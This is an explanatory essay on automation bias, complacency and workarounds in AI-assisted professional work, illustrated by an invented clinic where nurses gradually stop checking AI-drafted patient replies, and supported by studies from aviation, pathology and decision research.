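# Automation bias and user workarounds in AI-assisted professional work

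## What changes when professionals work with AI tools

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s, in studies of pilots who had begun to share navigation and fault-finding with cockpit computers. It also applies to office workers who use AI tools to draft letters, write code and summarise files. Employers commonly have a person check for the tools' mistakes, but how well this works depends on whether that person is still checking carefully months later.

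Besides developing automation bias in those months, people work around controls that slow them down and accept work that is slightly worse than it should be. They often don't notice changes in their own habits or in the tool. An invented clinic helps show how these problems are connected.

### Six months at a clinic

Patients write to the clinic through an online portal. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) drafts a reply to each message, and the staff review 50 drafts a week. The review screen shows each draft beside the patient's record, and the reviewer must tick a box before the reply can be sent.

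In the first month, the nurses check every draft against the record. This takes about four minutes a draft, or more than three hours a week, and they find little beyond some clumsy phrases, an old telephone number and one wrong dose. By the third month, they read the opening lines, glance at the rest and tick the box. In the fourth, a nurse discovers that replies filed as appointment reminders skip the review screen. The waiting room is full, so she files a few other replies as reminders too, and two colleagues copy her. In the fifth month, the vendor replaces the model with a cheaper one without telling anyone at the clinic, and the name on the screen stays the same. The new drafts are as polite and orderly as the old ones, but they contain fewer questions for the patient and occasionally fail to account for something in the record. These drafts still go to patients. By the end of the sixth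 month, the clinic has handled about 1,300 drafts, and no patient has complained.

The review screen, at least, is realistic. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that most health care organisations require a clinician to review a draft before sending it. TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients, nearly all of whom insisted on a clinician's review. The researchers recommend going further than a review requirement, with software that blocks unreviewed messages.

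Professionals' review does not always catch errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes the design. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians judged the drafts safe, according to a summary by epocrates, a clinical reference service. In the simulation, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, the trade magazine Medical Economics reported. The study was small, used fictitious patients and tested the physicians only once, so it cannot show whether their review gets worse over months.

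Records from working clinics also provide contrary evidence. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that their utilization rate for the drafts was only 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that other live pilots also found low uptake, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. The invented clinic is therefore not typical, because its staff have come to like the tool, and that is when checking can decline.

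### What changed, and what nobody noticed

*Checking* means comparing a tool's output with evidence that does not come from the tool. A nurse who opens the medication list to confirm a dose is checking. Rereading the draft and deciding that it sounds right does not count, nor does asking the same model whether it is sure. The clinic's staff checked often in the first month and rarely in the third.

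The reminder folder is a *workaround*, a way of getting the work done that departs from the procedure or control built into a system. Workarounds and reduced checking can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A nurse who uses the folder may still open every record, while a colleague who goes through the review screen 50 times a week may look at none. In that case, a manager who judged their checking by counting ticked boxes would wrongly rank the colleague above the nurse.

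Professionals also accept *plausible but degraded output*, which is fluent and looks complete but is wrong, or is less thorough or less suited to the task than it should be. A nurse who checks a draft against the patient's record will find a wrong dose because the two don't match. But if the draft should have asked how long the patient's cough has lasted and didn't, nothing in it contradicts the record, and the nurse will notice the omission only if she thinks of the question herself.

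Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with physicians' actual replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. TechTarget's *AI patient portal message may increase clinicians' cognitive burden* reports that models not adapted to the task wrote longer replies with too much diagnosis and treatment, and rarely included follow-up questions. Sarah Preum, who co-led the work, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". The researchers also infer that editing the drafts may take physicians longer than writing their own replies, but they leave measuring editing time to future work.

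Two changes at the clinic went unnoticed. One was that the staff stopped reading the drafts, though nobody decided to. When a manager asked in the sixth month, a nurse could say in good faith that she reviewed them all, because she did see every one.

The other was the vendor's unannounced change to its hosted model, known as a *silent update*. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines this as a change that materially affects what users see without a corresponding public disclosure, and describes such changes at several layers. A provider can alter the model itself, by training it further or by compressing it to reduce running costs. It can also alter what surrounds the model, such as the standing instructions sent with every request, the filters, or the rules that route requests to different models. It can serve different models through its chatbot and its programming interface,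 or swap models in the middle of a session. The clinic's staff could not have detected any of these changes from the product's name.

These two changes make each other worse. The staff base their trust on the output they saw in the first months, which came from a model that the vendor has since withdrawn.

A *commission error* is acting on wrong output from the tool. Suppose a patient asks whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the tool drafts a reply saying yes. Her record lists a blood thinner, which makes ibuprofen risky, so a nurse who sends the draft makes this error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. Suppose the clinic's tool marks urgent messages in red, and a patient mentions tightness in his chest in the last line of a request for a repeat prescription. The tool does not mark the message, so it waits until Monday.

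*Automation bias* can cause either error. It is clearest when the nurse has seen the blood thinner in the record but sends the draft anyway, assuming the tool must have accounted for it. *Complacency* is monitoring a tool less closely than its actual reliability and the stakes call for, as when staff give a reply about new symptoms the same two-second glance as one about parking. *Human oversight* is the arrangement by which people are meant to detect and correct a deployed system's errors. At the clinic, it takes the form of a rule that a staff member approves every reply, which on paper is the same in the sixth month as in the first.

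### Bainbridge's ironies and the cockpit studies

The worry is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that when designers consider human operators unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible, the designers' own errors become a major source of trouble. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

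Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose their fine timing and find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get that feel. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so operators whose skills have faded must handle a situation that requires more skill than usual.

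Monitoring a system is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor a system well once it has run acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The tick box on the clinic's review screen is a similar log, and people can tick it without noticing what they are reviewing.

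Bainbridge thought another irony was more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does it faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a system an impossible task. This argument applies only partly to the clinic, because a nurse can open the record and settle the question of the blood thinner in a few minutes. But she has little time, and little reason to suspect this draft more than the last 200.

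Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Switching to manual was a workaround, but one that increased human control. She also observed that automatic controllers can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Language models do poorly by that standard because their wrong sentences read as smoothly as their right ones. Such an error is a *silent defect*, meaning that it triggers no visible warning and only someone who looks for it will find it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

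Bainbridge reasoned largely from industrial experience and earlier studies. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied related questions using simulated flight. They used the term "automation bias" for the omission and commission errors people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut and stop seeking information for themselves.

### When relying on a tool is a mistake

Relying on automation can still improve overall performance, even when it leads people to miss some events. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students with an automated monitor missed more of the events that it failed to announce than students without one did, but responded correctly to more events overall (about 89% compared with 84%).

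How much professionals should rely on a tool depends on how reliable it is and how much is at stake. Suppose one in 5,000 of the clinic's drafts contains a dangerous error. If the staff check nothing, they will send one dangerous reply about every two years. If the rate is one in 50, they will send one every week. Skimming might be defensible at the first rate but is reckless at the second. The stakes also vary from message to message, so a nurse who skims appointment confirmations and checks every answer about medicines may be relying on the tool about the right amount. A nurse who rewrites every confirmation by hand relies on it too little, and uses time that could have gone to patients with harder questions.

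One bad reply does not prove automation bias, because even sensible spot-checking lets some errors through. Reliance can also become a problem without any change in the person's behavior. If the vendor's new model raises the rate of dangerous errors from one in 500 drafts to one in 100, and skimming catches none of them, the clinic goes from sending out one dangerous error every ten weeks to one every two weeks.

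The staff also can't easily tell how often drafts contain dangerous errors. If they checked 200 drafts thoroughly over four weeks and found no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or three such drafts a month. At that rate, there is roughly a 5% chance that 200 drafts would contain none. After the nurses begin to skim, they learn very little from a week in which they find no errors, since they would have missed most of them.

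### Automation bias with current AI

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest recent assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare. They treat automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and conclude that it persists with new AI tools. Both kinds of error have been documented in aviation and monitoring work with older, non-AI automation. For AI, they cite evidence from highly automated tasks and from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. They also describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their opinions moved towards the model's suggestions.

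Bengio and colleagues report that automation bias can arise when users overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effort result matters for the clinic, where ticking the box takes a second and rewriting a reply takes several minutes.

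It is less certain how far these findings apply to professional work. Bengio and colleagues report that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. They also note that outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice, and that long-term studies are scarce. An annotation experiment can show that effort discourages correction, but it can't establish how a nurse handles her thousandth draft when patients are waiting and she has had three months of good experience with the tool.

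Researchers explain what happened at the clinic in four ways. Some see reduced checking as a failure of attention, because people cannot keep looking hard for rare faults in a tool that is nearly always right, even if they intend to. Others see it as a reasonable choice, because checking takes time and a nurse who has found the drafts sound may do more good by using that time elsewhere. A third group blames the tool and its procedures, and regards workarounds such as the reminder folder as repairs that let staff do work the designers did not allow for. A fourth group argues that human review was never a reliable safeguard, so an organisation that counts on it to catch a system's errors is asking staff to do something they cannot do consistently.

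## The view that reduced checking is a failure of attention

Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have usually explained reduced checking as a failure of attention. On this view, the nurses at the clinic checked less because the drafts kept turning out fine and their attention drifted to more pressing work, such as answering the telephone or helping a patient at the desk. They did not weigh up the effort of opening 50 records a week and decide against it.

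### How attention drifts away from a reliable tool

People can follow only a few things closely at once, so their tasks compete for attention. Some tasks hold attention because neglect has immediate effects, such as when an aircraft drifts off course or a patient has to repeat a question. Monitoring a reliable machine is easier to neglect, because a person can stop for ten minutes and, nearly every time, nothing happens. People therefore neglect monitoring first when their workload rises.

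People can also use the tool as a substitute for looking, the shortcut that Mosier and colleagues described. A pilot who once scanned the gauges to check an engine now waits for a warning light, and assumes the engine is healthy if the light stays off. Because she is nearly always right, she has increasing reason to rely on the light, and she gets less practice reading the gauges.

Someone who monitors gauges may eventually look at them without taking in what they show. Similarly, a nurse reviewing a draft that resembles the previous 200 can look at a wrong dose and notice only that the draft looks like the others.

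In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together two sets of experiments that psychologists had mostly kept apart, one on operators who monitor a machine too loosely and the other on people who follow a decision aid's bad advice. They argue that complacency and automation bias "might represent different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena", and they give attention a central role in both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. People become careless after a long run without failures. Their trust drops after a single failure and then recovers slowly.

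Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence with a focus on health care. The likely influences they list go beyond attention and include inexperience with the task, trust in the system and interface design. But they also list cognitive load, from which they derive the testable prediction that people short of time should rely on the tool more.

### Simulated flight with an automated monitor

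In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency harms performance. Participants in a simplified flight simulator steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system missed some faults, which participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

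After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one with variable reliability. When Parasuraman and colleagues made watching the system the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

The second result is the most important, because it shows that people could see the failures and knew what to do about them, but missed them when they had something else to do. The effect of constant reliability is harder to interpret, because it is sensible to watch a machine more closely when its performance keeps changing, whether people do so by choice or by reflex. Either way, the effect is awkward for designers, since customers pay for steady reliability.

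In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested whether participants monitored automated gauges poorly only because they were looking at a steering display in the middle of the screen. They moved the gauges to the centre and had twelve non-pilots work with a system that either caught 87.5% of faults throughout or alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Those with constant reliability still monitored poorly, which fits the claim that people can look at a display without processing it.

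Experienced professionals show the same pattern. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air-traffic controllers a realistic simulation in which a device warned them several minutes ahead of conflicts between aircraft. Near the end, the device failed to warn of a conflict, and considerably fewer controllers spotted it than when they worked without the device.

Psychological theory lagged behind these findings. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* attempted to explain them with a computer simulation of a human operator as a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring, the effect of variable reliability, and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. Because the network has no motives, ordinary learning may be enough to produce the decline without anyone deciding to slack. However, several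 different mechanisms could produce the same results, so the simulation's fit to the findings is not enough to identify the right one.

### Missed events and bad directives

Monitoring a machine is a narrower job than working with one that gives advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied people working with a computer that monitored a simulated aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA describes the experiment in detail.

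Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six.

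Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided group therefore noticed about 59% of these events, and the unaided group noticed 97%. (Skitka's text gives 65% for the aided group, but the average number of misses implies 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

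Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated these results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits, but that reading leaves out most of the experiment. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, students who had it responded correctly to 83 and the others to 72. On the 12 where it failed, the totals in Skitka's report imply about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without. The aided group therefore got about 11 more events right when the aid worked and about six fewer when it failed, and came out ahead overall. Whether that trade-off is good depends on which events matter most, and in a real cockpit the rare failures might matter far more than the rest.

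Several details in the report complicate the attention explanation. The aided students steered no better than the others and found the work just as hard, although they should have steered better if their attention had simply moved from the gauges to the joystick. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave notice of about 81% of events when it gave notice of 94%. They followed its bad directives anyway, which looks more like habit than misplaced faith. However, students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors). This looks like delegation, which may have been deliberate.

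If people check less because their attention fails, telling them to check should not help much. Skitka tested this in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's directives, and others that they *must*. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

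The order to verify, the word on the screen and the presence of a second person made no reliable difference. Students who learned about the errors followed fewer bad directives (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 among students who heard only that they could verify), but they made no fewer omissions. This difference makes sense if attention is the cause, because a directive gives a person an occasion to remember the warning, which is missing when an event goes unannounced.

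Pilots in simulators have also made both kinds of error, so the errors are not limited to students earning course credit. Mosier and colleagues gave pilots of aircraft with computerised displays simulated flights with opportunities to make both. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared.

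The false memories support the attentional account better than the error counts do. A pilot who chose to skip a gauge should remember skipping it. In another simulation, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in an interview that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle rather than shutting it down.

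### What happens as errors become rarer

The automation in these experiments failed often, because researchers need enough failures to count. Commercial tools fail less often, and their makers try to reduce the rate further. Research on visual search suggests how rare failures affect the person checking.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other overlapping objects, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. People who keep finding nothing learn to stop searching sooner.

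Suppose the same miss rates applied to a reviewer of AI drafts. If 10% of 10,000 drafts contained an error, she would let through 160 of the 1,000 bad ones. If the vendor then cut the error rate to 1%, she would let through 30 of the 100 bad ones. Patients would be better off, but the number of bad replies reaching them would fall only about fivefold, even though the tool's error rate had fallen tenfold. If she kept her pace, the reviewer would spend as many hours catching 70 errors as she once spent catching 840. A manager who found in the early months that she caught 84% of errors would be wrong to rely on that figure later.

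These numbers come from experiments with pictures, where the target, such as a hammer in a suitcase, is visible to anyone who looks long enough. A nurse reviewing a draft that omits a blood thinner could study the text for hours without finding the problem, because the drug is listed in the patient's record. The effect probably carries over to her decisions about when to stop checking and whether to open the record at all, but the visual experiments don't show how strongly.

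Whether the effect is a failure of attention is also debatable. In a later set of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one but no less able to tell it from a harmless object. Someone who knows that targets are rare has a good reason to demand more evidence before reporting one, at least if false alarms are harmful. But the researchers tried several ways to get people to adopt a better standard, and most failed, which is harder to explain if people choose their standard freely.

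### Pathologists with an AI estimate on the screen

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the account on medical experts using a current kind of AI. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour material for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation that would have changed the patient's treatment.

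Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI model's estimate on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a working model, and the researchers did not invent any errors. The estimates were highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a measure proposed by Goddard and colleagues, the *negative consultation*. A case counts if the expert's first judgment was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second judgment was wrong too. A judgment is correct if it falls on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is a threshold for one method of DNA sequencing. Suppose the true figure is 30% and a pathologist working alone says 35%. Two weeks later the AI suggests 15% and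 she settles on 20%. This counts as a negative consultation because her estimate is now below the threshold.

In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, or about 7%, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct first judgment. Goddard and colleagues had found rates of 6% to 11% in other areas of medicine. In another 29 cases, correct advice led an expert to abandon a wrong first judgment. The experts' estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. When there was no countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI.

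The 7% is a share of all 560 judgments, not the chance that bad advice will mislead a pathologist. The 560 include judgments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, where no negative consultation could occur. The rate must have been higher among experts who were right and then received wrong advice. But the figure may also overstate the AI's effect. Pathologists vary a good deal in estimates of this kind, and nobody in the experiment judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 might have changed their minds anyway.

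Time pressure gave the attentional account only partial support. If hurried people check less, negative consultations should have become more common under the countdown, but there were 19 in 280 judgments both with and without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but they varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test the difference statistically because there were so few cases. Across all the assisted judgments, there was a small but statistically significant increase in reliance on the AI, as Goddard and colleagues would predict. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, the experts averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that a countdown is a poor substitute for the usual pressure on pathologists, which comes from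 a pile of waiting cases.

A bigger problem for the account is that these experts had only one task, a condition under which Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation very well. Rosbach and colleagues note that other researchers have also found automation bias in single-task settings, and that the difficulty of verifying the output may be part of the cause. This seems right, because estimating the share of tumour cells in a crowded image is harder than seeing that a gauge's needle is in the red zone. A pathologist can give the image her full attention and still be unsure whether she or the AI is closer. If she then moves towards the AI's estimate, she may be using it as a second opinion. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a rational person would give independent, well-meant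 advice roughly the same weight as their own judgment.

### How much checking would have been right?

In most of these experiments, researchers count the errors people missed and infer that attention failed. But the number of missed errors doesn't establish how closely people should have been watching.

In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Suppose a student who must also steer with a joystick, and who has a fairly reliable aid, does best by checking the gauges once a minute. She will miss five out of six red gauges that the aid fails to announce, even though she is checking as often as she should. An experimenter who saw only her misses would call her complacent. The experiment cannot rule this out because Skitka's description of the task specifies no penalty for missing a gauge or steering poorly. Researchers who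 compare operators with an ideal schedule of checks have taken this objection furthest, and some of them consider much so-called complacency reasonable.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) also argue that terms such as "over-reliance" may misrepresent why people make errors with computer support, and so lead organisations to the wrong remedy. Employers tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. If the clinic's nurses miss errors because a draft gives them no reason to look in the record, a course on staying alert will not help them much.

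This criticism only partly undermines the attentional account, which still explains the pilots' false memories and the poor monitoring of gauges in the middle of the screen better than a deliberate schedule does. To distinguish the two explanations further, researchers would have to measure checking directly and see which checks people drop first. If a nurse is saving effort on purpose, she should keep checking replies about medicines and stop checking appointment confirmations. If her attention is failing, a full waiting room should reduce her checking of both, including the checks she considers essential.

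## The view that checking less is a reasonable choice

Some researchers regard much of what psychologists call complacency as good sense. As a tool proves reliable, each further check is likely to find less, so it makes sense to spend the time on work where it does more good. An accountant who reworked a calculator's sums by hand, for example, would be wasting her client's money. The clinic's nurses may still have cut back too far on checking, but the number of bad drafts they missed isn't enough to show that they did.

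### How often a monitor should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made this argument in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. They objected to the word "complacency". In a passage reprinted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that using the word means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault.

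To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter must first work out how often a person should look, then show that the person looked less often. Moray called monitoring at the best rate "eutactic", people who look less often "complacent", and people who look more often "sceptical". Even a eutactic monitor misses some failures, like the student who looked at Skitka's gauges once a minute.

A small calculation shows how often it is best to check. Suppose a plant operator loses half a minute of other work each time she looks at a gauge. Faults appear at random, once every 400 minutes on average, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed is as bad as losing a minute of her work. If she looks every T minutes, she loses 0.5/T minutes of work per minute to looking. Each fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, which adds the equivalent of T/800 minutes of lost work per minute. The total loss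 is smallest when she looks every 20 minutes.

An operator who looks every 20 minutes is therefore keeping the combined loss from looking and from unnoticed faults as low as possible. But if an experimenter counts a fault as missed unless she reports it within five minutes, he will record her as missing three quarters of them. To meet his standard, she would have to look every five minutes, which would more than double the combined loss. If engineers made faults four times rarer, her best interval would rise to 40 minutes, so she should look less often at a more reliable machine.

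Bagheri and Jamieson developed a benchmark of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they measured how efficiently participants divided their attention, found the most efficient way to divide it, and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

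This result supports the view less than it may seem to. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so participants had no good reason to watch reliable automation differently. Bagheri and Jamieson give reasons to doubt that participants were complacent, but they don't show that participants monitored well.

### When a check pays

The same reasoning applies to someone reviewing AI output one piece at a time. Let *p* be the share of outputs that contain an error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a check that finds every error. Leaving an output unchecked costs p × L on average, so a check pays when

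p × L > c.

Suppose checking an output takes 5 minutes and fixing an uncaught error takes 80. Checking then saves time on average if the error rate is above 5/80, or 6.25%. At a rate of 10%, an unchecked output leads to 8 minutes of repairs on average, so checking is worthwhile. At 2%, the average is 1.6 minutes, and someone who keeps checking 50 outputs a week wastes nearly three hours. The same calculation applies to a person deciding whether to let an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) act without asking her first.

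The user doesn't know the error rate, so she has to estimate it as she goes. Statisticians often describe such an estimate with a *Beta distribution*, whose two numbers work roughly like counts of bad and good outputs. A user who starts from Beta(1,9) is about as sure of the tool as if she had already seen one bad output and nine good ones, and her average estimate of the error rate is 1/10. Each clean output she checks adds one to the second number, so after *n* clean outputs her estimate is 1/(10 + n). It is exactly 6.25% after the sixth clean output and 1/17, or 5.9%, after the seventh, when she stops checking.

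She stops checking after seven clean outputs, though she is not bored, lazy or distracted. If she had found one error along the way, she would have needed 22 clean outputs before stopping. Parasuraman and Manzey describe trust that drops after a single failure and recovers slowly. That response may be about right for a user who has seen only a few outputs, although it can look like an overreaction.

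Seven outputs are a small sample, though. If the tool's true error rate is 10%, there is a 48% chance that the first seven will contain no errors. Nearly half of users with this starting belief would then stop checking a tool they should keep checking, even though they had followed the rule correctly.

The rule also assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only half, the threshold doubles to 12.5%, and the same user would never start checking. People who follow the rule will therefore check least where errors are hardest to see, as in the pathologists' images. The rule also leaves out the practice a reviewer gets from checking, which may help her catch later errors.

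Even so, the rule gives a manager a better question than whether staff were complacent. Aerossurance describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist, to replace the label "complacent" with questions about how a person perceived a risk and how much risk they tolerated. A nurse who thinks one draft in 1,000 is wrong, when the true figure is one in 50, needs better information about the tool. If she knows the true figure and considers it acceptable, the manager has to talk to her about how errors affect patients.

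### Do people weigh costs in this way?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with a task or rely on an AI by weighing the drawbacks and benefits. They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that suggested one. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

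Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. Solving a maze that size alone is laborious, and tracing a line saves much of the work. When the AI gave its route as a list of words ("left, up, right"), which is slow to follow, participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no route.

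The rule would lead us to expect this, because a highlighted route makes checking easier and a list of directions hardly does. If better design cut the check in the worked example from five minutes to one, the threshold would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. The user who stopped checking after seven clean outputs would then continue until she had seen 71.

In another of the studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid each of 114 participants one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher.

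The attentional account could also explain some of these results. In an exploratory study, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw this version. The blue line makes checking easier, but it also catches the eye. The effect of the money is harder to explain by attention alone, though people may concentrate better when 50 cents is at stake.

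The two accounts are also more similar than they sound, because Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing of costs as subconscious. A nurse who weighs costs without knowing it could not explain her decision afterwards, and to an observer she would look much like someone whose attention had drifted. The researchers also warn that their results from mazes may not apply to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

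### The trap of stopping

If the vendor replaces the model and the error rate rises to 15%, the user who stopped checking after seven clean outputs should start again at once. Each unchecked output now loses her 12 minutes on average, more than twice the time a check takes. But her estimate of the error rate came from her checks, and she no longer makes any. It stays at 5.9% however bad the tool becomes, until a client complains or a colleague runs into one of the mistakes.

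If that takes six weeks, at 50 outputs a week, she will have passed on about 45 errors, which will take 60 hours to correct. Checking all 300 outputs would have taken 25 hours.

Her mistake is also harder to correct than the opposite one, because someone who underestimates the error rate stops checking and so never collects the evidence that would change her mind. Someone who overestimates it keeps checking and learns from the clean outputs that she was too cautious. The users who happened to get seven clean outputs from a tool with a 10% error rate have the same problem as her, even if the vendor changes nothing.

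A lack of complaints can feel like evidence that a tool is working well. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their site safely while trains were running, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. One safe walk was very weak evidence about the risk, just as a month without complaints is very weak evidence about a tool whose errors take six weeks to surface.

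*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) uses an economic model to show how people can end up unprepared without being careless. The people in the model plan for different contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. They are unprepared for a situation when it is improbable and the right response has little to do with the one that works in normal times. An AI tool that suddenly gets worse fits this description. On an ordinary day the efficient response to a draft is to send it, which doesn't prepare the nurse for a day when she needs to open every record.

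The simple rule leads to the trap because it accounts only for the error a check might find in the current output. A check also gives evidence of whether the tool is still as good as it was, which matters for every later output.

Suppose the user checks one output in ten, picked at random. At 50 outputs a week, this takes 25 minutes. While the error rate is 2%, catching errors saves her about 8 minutes a week, so she loses a net 17 minutes. If the rate then jumps to 15%, she will find her first error after about 67 outputs on average, instead of learning of the problem after 300. If she goes back to checking everything at that point, she saves about 28 hours. The spot checks therefore save as much time as they take if the tool gets this much worse about once every two years.

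She also has to give less weight to her older experience. A user who starts from the same belief, checks 100 outputs and finds no errors will estimate the error rate at 0.9%. One error raises that to only 1.8%, far below the threshold, so under the rule she would carry on as before. But this calculation assumes the error rate is fixed, and a vendor can change it overnight, so last spring's outputs should count for much less than last week's.

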